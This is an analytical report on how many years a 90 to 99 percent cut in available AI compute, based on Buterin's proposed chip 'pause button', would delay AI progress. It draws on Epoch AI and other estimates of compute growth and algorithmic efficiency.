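# How many years a tenfold cut in AI training compute would delay AI progress

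## The proposed cut and the terms of the calculation

Developers train AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, called its training compute, strongly influences what the model can do. Some proposals for slowing AI would therefore have governments or international bodies take most of the world's computing power out of use for a limited time. The resulting delay need not equal the length of the cut, because progress also comes from better methods and data, which can keep improving while most of the chips are idle. A two-year cut could set AI back by more than two years or by only a few months, depending partly on the facts and partly on what one means by delay.

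### Buterin's proposal

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, argued for speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all the defences, and somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin's first answer was legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment.

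Buterin wanted the ability to make the cut to be in place in advance, but no cut until warning signs appear. He held to that position in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports his reply that being ready to cut compute by 90 to 99 percent later would do more than slowing down at once.

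Every industrial-scale AI chip would carry a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would be the same for all devices, so nobody could keep one data centre running without authorising all the others. The target is a cut of 90 to 99 percent rather than 100 percent because the scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

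Buterin writes that the value of one to two years of delay "should not be overstated", but he seems to have meant "understated", because he claims in the same sentence that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no derivation of that ratio. It is a claim about how well people would use the time, and is little help in estimating how much time they would get. If he is right, the length of the delay matters a great deal, because each month would be worth years of ordinary preparation.

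Buterin also argues that cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast fight against the humans trying to stop it. This is a separate claim because it concerns the chips that run an existing system, while the delay to AI progress concerns the chips developers use to build the next one. A cut could succeed at one aim and do poorly at the other. Buterin calls the pause button a temporary stopgap because he expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

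The delay is harder to estimate because the size of the cut depends on how the signing bodies withhold signatures. If they stop signing altogether, all industrial chips stop, and the remaining 1 to 10 percent is largely consumer machines, which are scattered and awkward to use for one large training run. A developer might then lose far more than nine tenths of its usable compute. The signing bodies could instead sign in only one week out of ten, which would leave every data centre a tenth of its yearly operations. A tenfold cut in training compute is closer to this milder case.

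### Chips, rates and totals

Computer scientists count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A 90 percent cut leaves a tenth of the compute, so it removes one order of magnitude. A 99 percent cut, the upper end of Buterin's range, leaves a hundredth and removes two. Although the two cuts differ by only nine percentage points, the larger one leaves a tenth as much compute as the smaller.

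It helps to keep the number of chips, the speed at which they compute and the total for one training run apart. Take a developer with 10,000 chips, each of which does 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they work at a rate of 10^18 FLOP per second. Run them for ten million seconds, about 116 days, and the total comes to 10^25 FLOP. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

A cut reduces the rate of computation. Under Buterin's scheme, the chips would still exist, and their owners could switch them back on as soon as the signatures resumed. At a tenth of the rate, the developer in the example would get 10^24 FLOP from the same 116 days. It could still reach 10^25 FLOP, but only by training for a little over three years or by moving chips from other work.

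Unlike a direct cut in training compute, a moratorium on building data centres would limit the growth of the chip stock. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported on a March 2026 bill that would pause new data centres in the United States until national safeguards are in place. Chips already installed would keep running at full speed, so training runs could stay as large as before, and their growth would slow only later.

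### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in ability because one developer had better methods or data. Researchers measure this difference by comparing how much training compute it takes to reach the same capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defines software progress in its newsletter *Gradient Updates* as improvements in methods or data that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Examples include switching from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and filtering poor text out of the training data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from data. In this report, algorithmic efficiency includes the effects of both methods and data. If it triples, reaching the same capability takes a third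 of the training compute.

The same gain has another reading. A developer who keeps compute constant while efficiency triples gets the model that would once have needed three times as much. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

E = A × C

C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year, when A equals 1.

Suppose the best model of the base year took 10^25 FLOP to train. Some years later, methods are three times as efficient (A = 3) and the largest run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so effective compute is 6 × 10^25. A tenfold cut then reduces the largest run to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A is still 3, so effective compute drops to 6 × 10^24, below the base-year model's 10^25. To get back to 6 × 10^25 without more chips, developers would have to raise A from 3 to 30.

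Taking base-10 logarithms turns the product into a sum, log E = log A + log C. Growth rates in orders of magnitude a year can therefore be added, and a tenfold cut subtracts 1 from log C, however large the runs were before it.

Epoch AI calls this picture oversimplified. The formula treats an improvement as worth the same factor at every scale, but some improvements help large runs more than small ones, and a cut pushes developers back towards small runs. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example that the article cites, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took about 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. The apparent efficiency gain is large, but it depends on someone having already trained the larger model, and distillation can't take the small model beyond the larger one's capabilities.

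### Three meanings of delay

"The cut delays AI by a year" can mean at least three things.

- **Lag behind trend** is how many years earlier the uncut trend would have reached the level that the cut path has now. It changes from month to month.
- **Recovery time** is how long after the start of the cut a newly trained model first matches the best model from before it.
- **Lasting delay** is the lag that remains once a temporary cut has ended and compute has returned.

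A hypothetical timeline shows how far apart they can be. Without the cut, algorithmic efficiency grows by 1 order of magnitude a year and training compute by 0.5, so effective compute grows by 1.5. The cut holds training compute at a tenth of its level before the cut for two years. Researchers also have fewer chips for experiments, so algorithmic efficiency grows by only 0.75 a year. When the cut ends, compute jumps to where the trend would have put it, as could happen if factories had kept making chips and owners had installed them but left them unused. The timeline also assumes that training takes no time. The rates were chosen to make the answers come out in whole months and are not estimates.

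The table gives each quantity in orders of magnitude relative to the eve of the cut.

| Moment | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Uncut trend | Lag behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut begins | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 8 months |
| Month 16 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 16 months |
| Month 24, cut still on | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +3 | 20 months |
| Month 24, compute back | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3 | 4 months |

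On the first day of the cut, a new model has a tenth of the effective compute of the day before, a level the trend had passed eight months earlier. The lag then grows, because the trend rises faster than the cut path. By month 16, better methods have made up for the missing chips and a new model matches the best one from before the cut, so the recovery time is 16 months. The lag always equals the recovery time at that moment, because the cut path is then where the trend stood when the cut began. By the end of the cut, the lag has reached 20 months. When the chips are restored, the remaining shortfall is the half order of magnitude of algorithmic progress that researchers did not make during the cut, worth 4 months of the trend. If progress then resumes at its old pace, the lasting delay is 4 months.

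So one person could call this a 20-month delay and another a 4-month delay without disagreeing about anything that happened. Recovery time seems the most relevant of the three for the emergency Buterin has in mind, in which a system close to superintelligence starts doing dangerous things, because it measures how long nobody can train something stronger. But the models from before the cut still exist, and whoever holds them can run them on the remaining chips or distil them into cheaper ones. A distilled model might come close to the old best on a test well before month 16, without helping its developer surpass it. The lasting delay matters more for predicting when AI will reach a level still far off, at least if that happens after the cut has ended.

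The example also specifies the baseline for the 90 percent cut, which Buterin's figures leave unspecified. Compute stays at a tenth of its level just before the cut, which by month 24 is only a hundredth of what the trend would have supplied. A rule that allowed a tenth of the trend level at each moment would let training runs keep growing and would produce a smaller lag.

### From chips to dates

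The conversion estimates how large a training run the remaining chips allow, given the rate at which they compute. A developer's research compute includes final training runs, trial runs that search for better methods (experiment compute), and AI agents that do research, but not the chips that serve customers. Since developers can move chips between uses, a tenfold cut in available compute need not cut the largest run tenfold.

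The calculation next converts the size of the training run into effective compute. At the moment of the cut, this only requires multiplying by A. After that, effective compute also depends on how fast A keeps growing, which may itself depend on experiment compute. Modellers describe this dependence with an elasticity, the exponent that links an input to an output. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold cut in the input divides the output by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of zero, researchers would make progress just as fast with a tenth of the chips.

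The next step is to convert effective compute into capability, which requires a way to measure capability. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a forecasting model in which the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. A forecast of future compute then yields a delay. The slowdown it considers is milder than Buterin's cut, since compute keeps growing at a lower rate instead of dropping to a tenth. The forecasting model also assumes that there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without additional chips. The paper describes this assumption as contestable. If it is wrong, a cut that leaves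 software research running might delay progress much less than the model implies.

The last step converts capability into dates by finding when the uncut trend would have reached the same level as the cut path. The lag on the first day is the number of orders of magnitude lost divided by the number the trend gains per year. The growth rates are uncertain, and a trend twice as fast halves the lag from the same cut.

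## From fewer available chips to smaller training runs

A final training run, the one that produces a released model, uses only a small part of a developer's compute, so after a cut the developer can shrink its other work first. How much it can shrink that work depends on what the work is.

### How developers divide their compute

The historical reference point is OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on serving its models to customers. Only about $500 million of the research spending went to final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI thinks its training took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time)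 for 90 to 165 days. At the midpoints of those ranges and $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost about $430 million. These figures are rough, partly because the underlying documents date from September 2024 and contain projections for the last quarter.

OpenAI does not seem unusual in spending only a minority of its research compute budget on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared it with two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute when they went public. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

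All three percentages are shares of spending. Chips used for experiments sit idle more often, either between runs or after a failed job, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs. If it bought half as many, a final run with 10 percent of the spending would have about 18 percent of the FLOP.

The share of compute that serves customers changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers, with a larger share for research the year before. The newest figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion (27 percent) went to serving paying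 customers and at most $640 million to serving free users. At least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The filing doesn't separate final runs from experiments, so OpenAI's 2024 share of one tenth for final runs is still the best guide for a frontier developer.

### A developer with 100 units

A hypothetical developer has chips that supply 100 units of compute a year. It uses 50 for customers, 45 for experiments and other research, and 5 for one final training run. These figures combine OpenAI's even split between customers and research in 2025 with the one-tenth share of research compute that went to final runs in 2024. A 90 percent cut in compute leaves the developer 10 units, and a 99 percent cut leaves 1.

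| Use | Before the cut | 90% cut, same proportions | 90% cut, final run protected | 99% cut, same proportions | 99% cut, all for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Experiments | 45 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Final run | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 1 |

If the developer cuts everything in proportion, its final run shrinks from 5 units to 0.5. If it keeps the run at 5 units, the model is as large as before, but work that used to take 95 units has to fit into the other 5. The table splits those 5 equally between customers and experiments, which leaves customers with a twentieth of their previous compute and experiments with an eighteenth.

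Turning customers away only partly offsets the cut to the final training run. If the developer stops serving them and divides its 10 units between experiments and the final run in the old ratio of nine to one, the run gets 1 unit, a fivefold cut instead of a tenfold one. A developer with Anthropic's split would gain less, because two thirds of its compute already goes to research and internal use, and adding the rest raises that by a factor of only 1.5. Most of the compute that could be moved to the final run is in the experiments.

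A 99 percent cut would leave the developer with 1 unit of compute a year, too little to keep the original training run at full speed. That run needs 5 units, so it would take five years even if the developer used all its compute on it. If the cut lasted two years, the largest run the developer could finish in that time would use 2 units, or 40 percent of the original training compute, and would leave no compute for serving customers or running experiments.

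### What limits a larger training share

Customers pay for the rest of the operation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice its total compute bill, and it earned that with about a quarter of its compute. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80 percent of the company's planned infrastructure spending is either non-cancelable or due even if it doesn't use the capacity. It is less clear whether Anthropic would owe money for chips that a government had switched off. Under at least one contract, with the cloud company Nscale, it pays only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

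There is a technical limit to how much compute a developer can move from experiments to its final training run. Developers use experiments to find out which ideas work before committing to a large run, and some of the other research compute generates data for that run. A developer with a proven training method could skip much of this work once, but its next run would then have little new to build on. Safety research also competes for the same chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives safety research 5 percent of its compute. A developer that protected its final run by cutting everything else would also cut this research, which is part of the work the delay is supposed to make time for.

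Still, developers do change the share of their compute that goes to training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The share can also rise, but not for long. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI thought developers might keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share, even if their total compute grew more slowly. OpenAI's compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year. At those rates, the training share would have to more than double every year, so a developer that started at 10 percent would pass 50 percent in two years.

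The share of chips used for training also depends on how the authorities make the cut. If all chips could run only one week in ten, few customers would pay for the service, but training could stop and resume, so developers would probably shift towards training. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic already trains on some of its chips in the evening and pauses during the day, when customers need them. If a tenth of the chips ran all the time instead, customers would bid for them, and every chip kept for training would cost more in lost revenue.

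### Longer runs

A developer can also train for longer on fewer chips, and may have to, because a final run's share of the chips while it is underway can be larger than its share of the yearly total. If the 5 units in the example went into four months of training, the run used 15 percent of the chips during those months. After a 90 percent cut with a steady supply, only 10 percent of the original chips are running. The same run would take six months on all of them, or a year on half.

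With a tenth of its chips, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 at the original speed in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of that year, and a tenth of that is slightly less than even the low estimate for the GPT-4.5 cluster. By the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 1.74 million, so a tenth would have been more than enough to repeat that run at the same speed, but might not have been enough to repeat a newer and larger one.

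Developers had already been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods, and overtakes the longer run.

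A simplified calculation shows how a cut would change this. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date, and whatever a new run can draw on improves at a continuous rate g per year. Starting earlier adds computing time but locks in older methods. The effective compute of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. If chips and methods together improve threefold a year, g is about 1.1 and the best length is 11 months. During a cut the supply of chips stays flat and methods may improve more slowly. If improvement falls to threefold every two years, the best length doubles to 22 months. So the usual limits are probably too strict for a developer under a cut.

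Even so, longer training can't make up for the whole cut. Stretching a run of 90 to 165 days to nine months multiplies its compute by 1.7 to 3, and stretching it to 15 months by 2.8 to 5. Getting the full factor of ten would take two and a half to four and a half years. A developer also has less reason to stretch a run if the cut will end soon. If the chips come back in ten months, a developer that waits for them can do ten months' worth of reduced-speed training in one month. It finishes only a month later than if it had started right away, and in the meantime it can use its remaining chips to improve its methods. Longer runs make more sense early in a cut, or when nobody knows when it will end.

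### Pooling chips between companies

The size of the largest training run depends on how much compute one developer can assemble, so companies could offset part of the cut by pooling what they have left. Epoch AI's median estimates for five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3.5 times OpenAI's own compute. If all five pooled the tenth of their compute that remained, the joint project would have about 35 percent of what OpenAI had before the cut, making the effective cut a bit less than threefold.

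Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five companies together used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and other uses. The world total was between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents. A government project that took over every AI chip still running after a 90 percent cut would have 1.2 to 1.6 million, not far below OpenAI's 1.74 million before the cut. After a 99 percent cut it would have 120,000 to 160,000, still more than the high estimate for the GPT-4.5 cluster.

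Nobody is likely to get that far, because companies that compete for customers have little reason to train a model together unless a government makes them. They do trade chips if the price is high enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a rival's entire data centre, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Mixing different types of chips is also a technical obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the mixture at Colossus 1 made it unsuitable for training its owner's model, and Anthropic wanted it mainly for serving customers. Chips like these can still help training indirectly, by taking over customers from a cluster that is better suited to it. Joining several companies' fleets would be harder, since Anthropic alone uses chips designed by Amazon, Google,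 Nvidia and AMD.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, much of it from companies that build competing models, and Anthropic's filing lists this dependence as a risk. If the supply of chips fell tenfold and Google or Microsoft kept a larger share of the remaining chips for itself, a developer that rents from it could lose more than nine tenths of its compute.

### When tenfold means tenfold

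The training compute of the largest run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = available compute per year × the developer's share of it × the run's share of the developer's compute while it lasts × the length of the run in years

A tenfold cut in the world's supply of chips cuts a training run's compute tenfold only if the product of three other quantities stays the same: the developer's share of the chips, the fraction of that share it uses for the run, and the length of the run. In the simplest case, none of the three changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes part of this when it keeps training and experiment compute proportional to total research compute. (If "available compute" means operations actually performed, the run must also use its chips as efficiently as before.)

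The assumption seems more reasonable for a developer that expects to train several models during the cut, because it can't go without experiments for long. It is weakest for the first run after the cut begins, when the developer may already have a proven recipe. If the developer doubled that run's share of its chips and trained for one and a half times as long, the run's compute would fall by a factor of about 3.3 instead of ten.

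## Measured growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Converting a tenfold cut in training compute into years of delay requires growth rates for both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers have measured compute growth quite well up to 2024, but their estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year.

### Counting the FLOP of a training run

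Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. If they know the size of the model and the amount of training data, they use an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how the parameter should change. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

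If the size of a model is secret, analysts estimate its training compute from the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that the chips actually reach. In an example from Epoch AI, 100 H100s with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each run for two months at 30 percent utilisation and perform around 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is often a guess, and assuming 30 percent when the true figure is 45 percent makes the estimate a third too low.

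Epoch AI estimates growth rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' training compute against their publication dates. It repeats the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the slope varies. Its 2024 analysis covered "notable" models, such as those that were highly cited, set a record on a recognised test or had many users. Their training compute grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models since February 2022, the rate was 4.4-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

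The two central estimates are close, so there was no clear sign by 2024 of a change in growth. The second interval is much wider because the period is so short. Training compute rose by nearly nine orders of magnitude over fourteen years, so twofold errors in the figures for some models barely change the fitted slope. Over a little more than two years, it rose by only about one and a half orders of magnitude, and notable models released around the same time varied widely in size, which makes the slope less certain.

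The largest runs matter more for the delay than notable models in general. Growth in training compute for models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release averaged 5.3-fold a year from 2010, but it seems to have slowed to 4.2-fold (interval 3.6 to 4.9) around 2018. Epoch AI left two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of the 4.2-fold figure because most of their compute went into simulated games. With them included, the recent rate is 3.3-fold. Training compute for language models grew much faster, 9.5-fold a year from 2017, probably because they started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. After they caught up, around 2020, compute for the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

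Epoch AI's overall estimate is that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, and it checked this figure against known models. At fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest training run would have reached 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023. Epoch AI separately estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which came out that March, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that December.

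### Training runs and chips since 2024

There are no public compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't extend this trend line to the present in the same way, but they can still track the hardware. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast from 2025, compares three generations of training clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The largest models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Because each chip also became faster, total cluster speed would rise about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

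That is a little below Epoch AI's historical rate, but the comparison is rough. The third cluster was still a plan when the forecast appeared, and a cluster's speed only limits how large a training run its owner can do. The owner may choose a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Total chip fleets have also grown fast. OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's earlier figure of 2.2-fold growth was based on spending, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. But a dollar buys more computing power every year. If the improvement is about 1.4-fold a year, 2.2-fold growth in spending becomes about 3.1-fold growth in computing power, so OpenAI's fleet still seems to have grown faster in 2025 than the spending figures suggested.

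Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide is for a single moment, so it gives no growth rate. A reader replying to *Slowdown After 2028* expected computing power per square millimetre of chip to rise 1.35-fold a year and the area of AI chips produced to rise 1.65-fold. Each year's new chips would then supply about 2.2 times as much computing power as the previous year's. The largest training runs could grow about 3.4-fold a year, but only by using a larger share of all chips each year, which can't continue indefinitely.

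### Forecasts of slower growth

In 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth of compute to slow soon because larger clusters take longer to build, which lengthens the lead time between planning a new model and putting it into use. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost at once. Buying $30 million to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. At around $30 billion, chip makers have to upgrade their factories, which takes about two years. At $300 billion, they need new factories, which take four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of lead time, although a later passage in Epoch AI's article implies eight months.

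Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the new models earn, and then decide about the next, so longer lead times delay each later expansion. If OpenAI's compute, worth $15 billion in 2025, had kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that value in about 2035, an average growth of 1.5-fold a year.

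This estimate could easily understate growth. The Colossus 1 data centre took only 122 days to build, when one to two years was normal, and a government that wanted more compute could pay to shorten the other steps. OpenAI's growth showed no slowdown in 2025, though one year is limited evidence for judging a forecast that runs to 2035.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that cost will limit the growth of training compute. The cost of a leading training cluster has been rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a cluster for 2028 would cost $140 billion, which the forecast considers barely possible. One for 2030 would cost $770 billion, which it considers out of reach unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, clusters can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute is forecast to rise 2,000-fold between 2022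 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

The reader who projected the output of new chips thinks this slowdown is too severe, because chip factories would keep expanding and sellers' profit margins would shrink. That reader puts long-run growth at about 1.56-fold a year. On either estimate, training compute growth would fall from 0.6 or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to between 0.15 and 0.2. A tenfold cut would then undo many more years of compute growth than it would today.

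### Two ways to measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from what different models achieve with a known amount of compute. One method measures how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Researchers choose a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and find the first model that reached it. They then look for later models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. If the first model needed 10^25 FLOP and one two years later needed 10^23, efficiency rose tenfold a year.

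According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can vary by around a factor of ten depending on the benchmark and the score researchers choose. Progress looks slow if the score is easy, because early models could have reached it with somewhat more compute. If the score is hard, progress looks extremely fast, because early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it.

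The other method fits one statistical model to many AI models, using their compute, date and performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this in effect averages over all the possible scores. But the method needs a lot of good data. Researchers must also assume a formula for how performance improves with compute, and that formula is unlikely to be exactly right.

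Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a formula of this kind. They began with a scaling law, which relates a model's error to its number of parameters and its training data, and let both become more effective over time. With the constants renamed, it reads

L = P / (N × e^(nt))^α + Q / (D × e^(dt))^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and t is the number of years since a base year. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The exponents α and β describe how much a larger model and more data help, and P and Q are constants. The rates n and d describe algorithmic progress. If d is 0.5, for example, a token of training data is worth e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much each year as the year before. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add, and algorithmic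 efficiency grows by a factor of e^(n+d) a year.

### The main estimates

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on three standard collections of text. They compared around 90 versions of the formula and kept those that best predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. This is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64, and later authors round it to threefold. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

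*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of loss to compare models, including models never tested on the same benchmarks. It fits 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks all at once, giving each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, which puts old and new models on one scale. A model is expected to score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on an easier one.

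They then described each model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within a family that shares one training recipe, because differences in compute then explain most of the differences in capability. They had enough data for three families, all made by Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

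This result fits the compute trend fairly well. In the same study, the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data account for about 0.3 of that, and the other 0.25 is what training compute would add if it grew about 4.4-fold a year. The check is rough because the two figures come from slightly different sets of models. The sixfold estimate is also very uncertain because k differs so much between families. The gain is fourfold a year with k from Llama 2 and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 when they include statistical error.

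The fastest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. It uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. The median reduction across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that Scher weighted by judgement was nearly 60-fold. He doesn't fully trust either number. For the following year he expected a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

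Anson Ho, who is first author on both statistical studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency, counting all stages of training, grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. He presented this as a judgement that might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Models from | Yearly gain | Interval | Orders of magnitude a year |
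|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) | 0.45 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× (range) | 0.8 (0 to 1.7) |
| MIRI (2025), measured | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | none given | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| MIRI (2025), expected for the next year | – | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) |
| Epoch AI (2026), judgement | – | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |

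Agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho worked on three of them and Scher's compute figures come from Ho's employer. Ho also lists an estimate of threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, with an interval of 2 to 40, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. That estimate would mean algorithmic efficiency has been growing more slowly than training compute, while Ho's own guess would mean it has been growing faster.

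### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring two different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The main result of the 2025 benchmark study is closer to frontier progress, which is how much the most capable models improve because of better methods and data rather than extra compute.

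Catch-up is probably faster because later developers know that the goal is reachable, may know how the first developer reached it, and can train on the earlier model's outputs. The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than it needed. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from the company now called SpaceXAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year, so some of the compute saved must reflect already existing differences between the two companies.

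Still, the distinction seems to explain only part of the gap between sixfold and sixtyfold. Ho and colleagues also applied the catch-up method to their own data, splitting the capability scale into ten overlapping bands and measuring how fast the minimum compute needed in each band fell. The median was about tenfold a year, less than twice their main estimate. Estimates for individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and two neighbouring bands gave 3-fold and 400-fold. Each band contains only six to twelve models, so one unusual model can greatly change its estimate.

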